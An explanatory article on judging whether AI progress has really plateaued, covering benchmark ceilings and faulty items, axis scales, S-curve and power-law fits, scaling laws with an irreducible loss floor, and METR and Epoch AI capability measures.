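# How to tell a real slowdown in AI progress from benchmark ceilings, S-curve fits and noise

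## What a claimed plateau says, and how AI progress is measured

A plateau in AI progress is a lasting fall in the rate at which the best AI systems become more capable, either to near zero or to well below the earlier rate. People usually infer one from benchmark scores that have stopped rising. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside evaluators score each new model. The models that matter most are frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date.

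Take an invented example. A benchmark has 500 questions. The best model answers 60% of them correctly in the first year, 81% in the second, 91% in the third and 92% in the fourth. The line on the chart climbs and then goes flat. At least seven things could have produced the flat stretch:

- The benchmark is full. If the answer key is wrong for 7 or 8 questions in every 100, then 92% is about the most that any model can score.
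- The axis hides the gain. One point near the top may take as much new skill as ten points in the middle, and a rise from 92% to 96% looks small although it halves the errors.
- The score carries error. With 500 questions, chance alone moves a score near 92% by a point or so in either direction, so a model that is truly two points better will sometimes post the same number.
- No developer happened to release a major model that year, or the strongest one stayed inside the company.
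- Developers added less computing power, data or staff than in earlier years. Progress does slow in this case, but more spending can revive it.
- The judges cannot see the gain. Where people mark the answers instead of an answer key, they may be unable to tell a good answer from a better one.
- AI progress has really slowed, and new models are barely more capable than old ones on any fair test, even though developers keep increasing what they put in.

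Several of these can be true at once, and most have a counterpart that makes progress look faster than it is. A new benchmark may suit the latest models, a lucky run may raise one score, or several releases close together may put a year's gains into one spring. In one version of its data, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, draws a straight line from each record-setting model to the next. Without that step, more frequent releases would make progress look faster even if it weren't.

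### Turning the claim into something testable

Loose claims about a plateau in AI are common. In November 2026 a panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence concluded that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more computing power and data, was running short of new high-quality data and had become too expensive at the frontier. The headline over Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described scaling as running out of road. A day later Epoch AI announced that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's general capability index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. The two statements are compatible because the panel was describing inputs, and it expected further progress from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

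"AI has plateaued" becomes testable once the speaker specifies the quantity being measured, its scale, the models included, the period and the size of the slowdown.

Whether AI progress seems to have slowed can depend entirely on what is measured. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Developers use it to build reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. An analyst who followed only the loss would have concluded that progress stopped between the two models. Epoch AI's results also varied by measure when it looked for a change of pace on four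 of them. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on three and none on the fourth, which it had built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. The fourth result is weak evidence of steady progress, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

The choice of scale matters because equal steps on one scale can be unequal on another. Suppose the best models can handle 2-hour tasks in one year, then 4-hour, 6-hour and 8-hour tasks in the next three years. Task length grows by a steady 2 hours a year, but the first increase doubles it and the last raises it by a third, so progress appears to slow when measured in doublings.

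A claimed plateau can cover all models or only the public frontier, which excludes models that companies have not released. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running table from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers only some public models. At one point in 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Progress inside companies is harder to check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one figure that was disclosed, an estimated 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own index, though the cause is uncertain.

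A claimed slowdown also needs a baseline period. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put its doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. These are about 2.7, 2.0 and 1.7 doublings per year. A later year with a doubling time of 185 days would therefore be a slowdown compared with 2025 but a speed-up compared with the longer record.

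The size of the fall separates three situations that the word "plateau" tends to blur. Start with a time horizon of 10 hours and let one year pass:

| What happens to the pace | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 pace continues | 135 days | 65 hours |
| The pace returns to the longer record | 210 days | 33 hours |
| The pace falls to half that of 2025 | 270 days | 26 hours |
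| Progress halts | none | 10 hours |

If growth returned to its longer-run rate, anyone who had extrapolated from 2025 would be disappointed, but the horizon would still more than triple in a year, so calling this a plateau would mislead most listeners. It would be more reasonable to use the word for a lasting fall to half the earlier pace, provided the speaker specifies that the pace has halved.

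With all five parts in place, a claim might read: from January 2027 to December 2028, the record score of publicly released models on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose less than half as fast, in points per year, as it did from September 2024 to December 2026. This claim is useful because it can turn out to be false. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts much too conservative, but warned that the 95% range around the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

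### Four shapes of growth

Whether a pace has fallen also depends on the curve that progress was following before. Four curves recur in the debate.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time: y = a + bt, where t is time and b is the yearly gain. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time: y = a·e^(ct). Its doubling time is constant at ln 2 / c, or about 0.69 / c.

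In a power law, y = a·x^p, multiplying the input x by a fixed factor always multiplies the output y by another fixed factor. Doubling x, for example, multiplies y by 2^p. The input can be time, but in AI it is often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If p = 0.5, a developer must quadruple compute to double the output.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, is y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). It starts out like an exponential with growth rate r and slows as it approaches K, the asymptote, which it never passes. The curve is steepest at t₀, the inflection point, where y is half of K. After that, its yearly gains shrink.

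The table follows one example of each for eight years. All four begin at 10.

| Year | Linear: 10t | Exponential: 5·2^t | Power law: 10t² | Logistic: K = 160, r = 0.69, t₀ = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 34 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 56 |
| 5 | 50 | 160 | 250 | 83 |
| 6 | 60 | 320 | 360 | 109 |
| 7 | 70 | 640 | 490 | 130 |
| 8 | 80 | 1,280 | 640 | 143 |

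In year 2 the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 5%, which is less than the error on many AI measurements. By year 8 the exponential is nine times the logistic. The power law's yearly gain rises every year, from 30 to 150, while its percentage growth falls from 300% to 31%. An analyst could call that acceleration or a slowdown, depending on which of the two measures they used, without making an arithmetic error.

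Analysts often add constants so that a curve doesn't have to start from zero. Epoch AI, for example, fits an exponential, y = a + b·e^(ct), and a power law in time, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p.

### What the measures measure

The simplest measure is a score on a single benchmark, usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The score is concrete and easy to obtain, but it distinguishes models only within a limited range, which they cross quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score can't separate a bad model from a terrible one when both get 0%, or a very good model from a superb one when both get 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so near its ceiling that evaluators can no longer tell them apart. The ceiling is the highest score that the benchmark can register, often below 100% because some items are faulty.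 Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's published overview, with a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Each AI model gets a single score, somewhat like an IQ score, so models from different years can be compared even if they never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores, but a steeper or flatter trend line is meant to indicate faster or slower progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in ECI corresponded to exponential growth in time horizon.

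METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR reports that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human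 completion times and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Each of these measures records success on chosen tasks under chosen conditions, and developers can train for those tasks, so none of them measures capability directly. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate the organisation. It concluded "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), in the same issue of *The Epoch Brief* that listed the latest top scores on its index.

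The gap between benchmark results and real work may be widest for tasks that a program cannot check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those for real work. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, so it would not be evidence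 of a slowdown. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that benchmark trends overstate how fast AI is improving at real work.

The ECI, the time horizon and Epoch AI's mathematics index all showed the speed-up described above. But all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about progress in general.

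### False alarms and missed slowdowns

People judging whether AI has plateaued can make two errors: a false alarm, where they declare a plateau although the pace has not fallen, and a missed slowdown, where they attribute a real fall in pace to noise or a benchmark ceiling. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when it has happened, so a test with 80% power misses one such slowdown in five. Demanding stronger evidence makes false alarms rarer but missed slowdowns more common. More data can reduce both, but requires waiting.

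A government that wrongly concludes AI progress has slowed may cut the staff who test new models, or delay rules until systems it had not planned for arrive. A research group may spend three years on a weakness that the next generation of models does not have. Benchmarks already feed into regulation, including decisions under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), so a misread chart can have legal effects. When a real slowdown goes unnoticed, governments and companies build power lines and data centres for demand that does not come, and researchers drop slow, careful projects because they believe there is no time. Constantin reports that the Stanford panel found investment in data centres and chips had already surpassed earlier booms, which raises the cost of missing a slowdown.

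How sure a planner needs to be before acting on a suspected plateau depends on the relative harm of a false alarm and a missed slowdown. If a false alarm does three times as much harm, acting makes sense only when the probability of a real slowdown exceeds 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. A single flat chart rarely raises the probability that high. For example, real slowdowns might occur in one year out of ten and flatten the chart 80% of the time, while benchmarks near their maximum score, gaps between releases and other causes flatten it in 30% of other years. The probability of a real slowdown, given a flat chart, is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. A second flat chart is stronger evidence if its benchmark has plenty of hard questions left and there was no gap in releases. If such a chart goes flat in 80% of years with a slowdown but only 5% of years without one, and the two charts' errors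 are independent, the probability rises to about 83%.

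## Linear and logarithmic axes

The choice of axes can make steady progress look like a stall. Evenly spaced marks on a linear axis increase by a fixed amount, such as 10, 20 and 30, while those on a logarithmic axis increase by a fixed factor, such as 1, 10 and 100. The horizontal axis of a progress chart often shows compute or cost and the vertical axis shows the score, and the two can mislead in different ways.

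### Compute on the horizontal axis

Researchers usually describe what extra compute buys with a power law for pretraining loss, a model's prediction error:

L = E + A / C^b

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and the exponent b sets how fast loss falls. E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates E with the loss of the best possible predictor, which more compute and data do not change.

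The best-known early version of the law, which OpenAI published in 2020, had no E and put b at about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. To halve loss, C^0.05 has to double, so compute has to grow by a factor of 2^20, about a million. For a model with a starting loss of 6, the formula gives:

| Compute (first run = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 |
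| 10 | 5.35 |
| 100 | 4.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.79 |
| 100,000 | 3.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.01 |

On two linear axes, this curve drops steeply at the left edge and then runs almost flat. About three quarters of the fall occurs in the first hundredth of the horizontal axis, up to 10,000. Someone who saw only the flat part would probably call it a stall, and could fit an S-curve that levels off even though the formula does not.

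With a logarithmic compute axis and a linear loss axis, the points form a curve that gradually flattens. The first tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 0.65, and the last reduces it by less than 0.4. On two logarithmic axes, the points form an exactly straight line with a slope of −0.05. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research organisation Forethought, redraws OpenAI's result with compute on the vertical axis, which produces a steeply rising curve. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

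The same law holds along the whole curve, including the part that looks flat on a linear chart. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, but the first increase adds 9 units of compute and the sixth adds 900,000, so the reduction in loss per added unit is more than 100,000 times smaller for the sixth. If developers multiply compute by a fixed factor each year, loss falls by a constant percentage each year.

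### When the line bends on logarithmic axes

On log-log axes, a real departure from the power law would put the largest training runs above the line through the smaller ones, and the gap would widen as compute grew.

The irreducible loss, E, also bends the line. On log-log axes, the slope is −b(L − E)/L, where L is the total loss and b is the scaling exponent. The slope is close to −b when loss is far above E, but it shrinks towards zero as loss approaches E, even though b stays the same. If E is 1.8, b is 0.17 and loss starts at 3.0, the first tenfold increase in compute cuts total loss by 13% and the sixth cuts it by 3%. Each increase cuts the reducible loss, L − E, by 32%. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) shows that a floor can make a true exponent of 1/3 look like 0.05 to 0.1, and that the transition is rather sharp.

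Some of the early exponents were too low for this reason. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six models from the open Pythia series with and without E. Leaving it out roughly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. They also refitted the data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which had revised OpenAI's law, and got an E of about 1.82 and a compute exponent between 0.16 and 0.18, more than three times OpenAI's figure. At those values, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 to 75 times the compute, instead of the million times implied by OpenAI's exponent. No amount of compute could halve a total loss of 3, because 1.5 is below the floor of 1.82.

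Ord observed that Chinchilla's curve is not quite straight on log-log axes and concluded that its returns were even worse than a power law. That is correct for total loss, but an unchanged power law with a floor on the loss produces the same bend, so the bend is not evidence that returns have started to deteriorate.

Subtracting E before plotting would straighten the line, but only if the estimate of E is very accurate. In the example above, the reducible loss after a millionfold increase in compute is 0.11. An analyst who estimated E at 1.75 instead of 1.80 would calculate 0.16, and the line would flatten into a false plateau. An estimate of 1.85 would give 0.06, and the line would steepen, falsely suggesting an acceleration.

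Current models may be close enough to the floor for this to matter. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, extrapolated from publicly released models. Kimi-K2-Base, the best model it measured, had a loss of 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had 0.682. Kimi's total loss is only 6% lower than DeepSeek's, but if the floor is right, its reducible loss is about half of DeepSeek's. The floor is uncertain, though, and the paper also tries values up to Kimi's loss.

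*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly data can determine the floor, E. The researchers trained models of 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text and fitted a single power law to the results of AdamW, a standard training algorithm. The exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how large they allowed E to be. A sum of two power laws, with exponents of about 0.21 and 0.03, fitted better. At 100 petaflop-hours of compute (3.6 × 10^20 operations), which is within the range of the experiments, all three formulas give a loss of about 2.6. At 100 million petaflop-hours, the single power laws give 1.3 with the lower exponent and 1.6 with the higher one, while the sum gives 1.7. A model that reached 1.6 would therefore be well short of the first prediction but slightly better than the last.

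To make a convincing case that the law has failed, an analyst would have to fit the curve to small runs, with E left free, and publish a predicted range of losses for larger ones. Several large runs would then have to miss that range on the same side. One bad run is weak evidence because the developer may have tuned it poorly. Barkeshli and colleagues discarded the five highest losses in the Chinchilla data for that reason.

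### What a straight line costs

A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis can also make progress seem to require less compute than it does. If a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, each 10-point gain requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord contrasts charts that have a logarithmic horizontal axis with the usual plot of Moore's law, which puts the number of transistors on a logarithmic vertical axis. The Moore's law plot makes exponential growth look modest by showing it as a straight line. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes progress look steady even when it requires exponentially rising costs. OpenAI used one to present o1, its first reasoning model, whose accuracy on a mathematics competition rose in a nearly straight line. Ord points out that brute force can produce a similar line. When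 other researchers ran models many times on each problem and kept the best answer, scores on several benchmarks rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, at least between scores of about 20% and 80%.

Progress can falsely appear to accelerate in the same way. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored up to 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with 32% for o1. However, the high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Ord assumed that the cost of a given result fell about fourfold a year, which made a thousandfold difference in compute equivalent to about five years of progress. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. It would be fairer to run both models at overlapping costs and check whether o3's curve was steeper or levelled off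 at a higher score.

Ord's critics mostly accept his arithmetic but dispute the conclusions he draws from it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* agrees that returns are logarithmic, but notes that someone could have predicted stagnation in 2023, before developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It also estimates that better algorithms triple effective compute each year, while hardware improves by a factor of 1.4. Together these increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even without a larger budget.

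Ord responds to the point about algorithms by arguing that they reduce the resources needed for progress by a constant factor without improving the exponent. Experiments by Ferbach and colleagues provide some support for this, as the long-run exponent was 0.029 or 0.030 for all five training algorithms. But Barkeshli and colleagues found preliminary evidence that setting up small models differently raised the exponent for model size from about 0.35 to 0.5.

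Even if the exponent never improves, Ord's argument does not imply that progress over time must slow. If algorithms and hardware together cut costs by the same factor every year, models move the same distance along a logarithmic compute axis every year, and their scores keep rising at the same pace. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord himself expected only "a bit of slowdown" within the year and thought that developers could still scale up reinforcement learning by a factor of ten or more.

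People also dispute whether the benefits justify the cost. Ord concedes that real-world value may rise much faster than technical measures of quality. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, a commenter considered a model that can do tasks twice as long. If that model is worth exactly twice as much, value cannot keep up with compute costs that more than double, but the commenter thought this premise implausibly simple. The scaling law was also useful to developers despite its low exponents. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the fact that it holds over many orders of magnitude, which let developers predict the performance of an expensive model from cheap ones.

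### Accuracy per step and length of task

The vertical axis can hide progress even when compute is not on the chart. Suppose a task consists of n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and one error ruins the task, the model succeeds with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that the model completes at that rate:

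n = ln s / ln p

For 50% success, n is about 0.693 / (1 − p) when p is close to 1. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore multiplies the length of the task by about ten.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The rise from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to see on an axis that runs from 0 to 100%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also uses the formula in reverse, to calculate accuracy per step from task length. If task length doubles at regular intervals from 1 step to 64, accuracy per step goes from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. A benchmark of short questions would therefore show a plateau while the length of tasks a model can complete kept growing exponentially.

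Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep going on a task with no difficult steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then received words one at a time, looked up their values and kept a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own. The seven models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out their reasoning.

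All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although they were barely more accurate on the first step.

In a second test, models received many words at once and were scored on the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six words. Among the reasoning models of the time, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step had been independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would have been 99.99% and Claude's 99.95%. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points would then account for a fivefold difference in length.

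The experiments also show where the independence assumption fails. At a constant accuracy of 99%, a model would have completed 69 steps, but models that began with near-perfect accuracy failed much sooner because they became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more errors there were in a model's history, the more it made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not fall, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

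The formula overstates how far a model will get if self-conditioning occurs, and understates it if the model can notice and correct its mistakes or if some tasks are much easier than others. For example, if accuracy per step is 99.9% on half the tasks and 98.1% on the other half, the average is still 99%, but the model has a 50% chance of completing 115 steps rather than the 69 the formula predicts. METR reported uneven results for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length, which suggests that such differences are common. Sinha and colleagues also caution that success on their artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The formula is therefore good evidence that a flat accuracy chart can conceal large gains, but a poor way to calculate their size.

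### Choosing the vertical scale

It would be tempting to conclude that task length is the correct scale and accuracy the wrong one. But there is no known unit of AI capability in which equal steps always mean equal improvement. Take an invented record of accuracy per step over four years, and convert it with the same formula:

| Year | Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Steps at 50% success | Gain in steps | Growth factor |
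|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | | 7 | | |
| 2 | 96% | 6 | 17 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 2 | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.8 | 57 | 23 | 1.7 |

Progress slowed every year when measured in percentage points or growth factor, but sped up every year when measured in steps. Any curve that keeps rising is straight on some scale and bends up or down on others. So a gradual bend can't show that AI progress has slowed unless there is a reason to prefer the scale on which it appears.

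Some findings do not depend on the choice of scale. If capability stops rising altogether, the line is flat on every scale that could still register an improvement. Similarly, if the slope suddenly halves on one scale, it also suddenly halves on any smooth conversion of that scale. But a scale that isn't smooth, for instance because a harder set of questions takes over from an easier one, can itself cause a sudden change of slope.

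For gradual changes, the analyst should choose the scale before looking at the disputed period:

1. Use the unit in which equal steps matter equally for the decision at hand. If every error costs a company the same amount, that unit is the number of errors.
2. If no unit stands out, use the scale on which progress was closest to a straight line during the baseline period, leaving out the disputed data.
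3. Write the choice down, along with one alternative, and report both results. If they disagree, the finding is that progress slowed on one scale and not on the other.

Suppose a company in the invented example runs jobs of 50 steps and earns money only when a job finishes without an error. The share of jobs that do so rises from about 1% in the first year to 13%, 36% and 55% in the next three. For this company, progress is slower in the fourth year than in the third but faster than in the second, and none of the table's columns shows that pattern.

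## Checking whether a benchmark has reached its ceiling

A percentage score can't exceed 100%, however it is plotted. If the best model scores 92% and the record rises by a point a year, the rise must end within eight years, even if AI keeps improving. It will end sooner if faulty questions put the ceiling below 100%. An analyst needs to know where the ceiling is before treating a flat score as a sign of a plateau in AI progress.

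### Why a bounded score flattens

In an item response model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability, θ, and the difficulty of the question, b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Suppose every question on a benchmark has difficulty 0, and the best AI model's ability rises by one unit each period.

| Period | Ability | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
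| 1 | −2 | 12% | |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

The gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though the pace of progress hasn't changed. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a longer, gentler curve, but it flattens too. At the bottom of the curve, gains grow instead. If ability had started at −4, the first gains would have been 3, 7 and 15 points, so a new and very hard benchmark tends to show acceleration in its early years even if progress is steady.

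Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), converts it back into ability and restores the equal steps, but only if a score of 100% is possible. Suppose that 5% of the questions are faulty and no model gets credit for them. The last three scores in the table become 84%, 90% and 93%. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would calculate steps of 0.62 and 0.38 instead of 1 and 1, and would report a sharp slowdown. Using ln(s / (0.95 − s)), which accounts for the true ceiling of 95%, corrects the error. But if the analyst estimated the ceiling at 94%, one point too low, the same two steps would become 1.2 and 1.6, and progress would falsely appear to accelerate.

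Benchmark scores have levelled off near their ceilings while AI was improving rapidly. In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI described minimal progress on most of the benchmarks in the institute's annual AI Index. The best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Parli attributed the lack of progress to the tests and called for new ones. The interview appeared in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

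### Where the ceiling really lies

A faulty question may have a wrong answer key, a contradiction in its wording or several defensible answers. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mentions ten stalls and later twenty. In programming benchmarks, the fault is often in the hidden tests used to grade solutions. The tests for one task require a function name that the instructions don't give, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

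If a share f of the questions is faulty, and an otherwise perfect model matches the answer key on a share g of those, its score is:

ceiling = 1 − f(1 − g)

If 5% of the questions in a 500-question benchmark are faulty and a model never matches the answer key on them by luck, the ceiling is 95%, or 475 questions. If all the faulty questions have two defensible answers and the model picks the one in the key half the time, the ceiling is 97.5%.

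Measured error rates in benchmarks vary widely. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several frontier models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used the Vendrow team's labels for 997 GSM8K questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* report more recent audits of harder benchmarks.

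| Benchmark | Tasks | Number checked | Faulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | Multiple-choice questions | 270 | 2 (1%) | Vendrow and colleagues |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 997 | 88 (9%) | Truong and colleagues |
| TabFact | Statements about tables | 200 | 30 (15%) | Vendrow and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | 82 (59%) | OpenAI |
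| SWE-Bench Pro | Longer software tasks | 731 | 200 to 249 (27% to 34%) | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 350 | 147 (42%) | Epoch AI |

About 9% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the share as 42%, citing Truong and colleagues. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which is the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. The 42% therefore means that 21 of those 50 questions were faulty.

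Models can score higher than 100% minus the share of faulty questions, even when that share is correct. Vendrow and colleagues found 27 faulty questions in a sample of 300 from GSM8K, which would imply a ceiling of 91%, but frontier models were already scoring around 95%. Only one of the 27 was a sound question with a wrong answer in the key. The rest were badly written, and a model can often guess what the writer meant. Some faults even raise scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, some tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes, which may partly explain why the best model reached 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks are broken.

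A benchmark's ceiling is unknown until someone audits it for errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written before the FrontierMath audit, reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. The audit found errors in 42%, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts. The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Comparing an older model's score on the first version with a newer model's score on the second therefore overstates progress. Epoch AI avoided this by retesting a selection of earlier models.

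### What a fitted asymptote means

Without an audit, an analyst might try to estimate the ceiling from the shape of the curve. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the record scores on each of five benchmarks, using models released between 2019 and 2025. The Gompertz curve, y = K·e^(−b·e^(−ct)), is an S-curve that is steepest at about 37% of its asymptote K, compared with 50% for the logistic curve, and takes longer to level off.

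| Benchmark | Record scores used | Best fit | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | Straight line | None |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | Straight line | None |

The 94% for MMLU is where a logistic curve fitted to seven record scores levels off. That is a plausible ceiling for a test with some faulty questions, but the curve would look the same if the questions were perfect and the models had reached a limit of their own. Either way, it would not mean that AI had reached 94% of its potential.

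The fits are also fragile. Each S-curve has four adjustable parameters, which is a lot for seven points. Krakauer chose between the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better. For MMLU, the logistic curve scored 25.9, the Gompertz 26.1 and the line 27.0, differences that statisticians usually consider too small to be conclusive. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so an asymptote of 104% is impossible, and a rising straight line must eventually pass that limit too.

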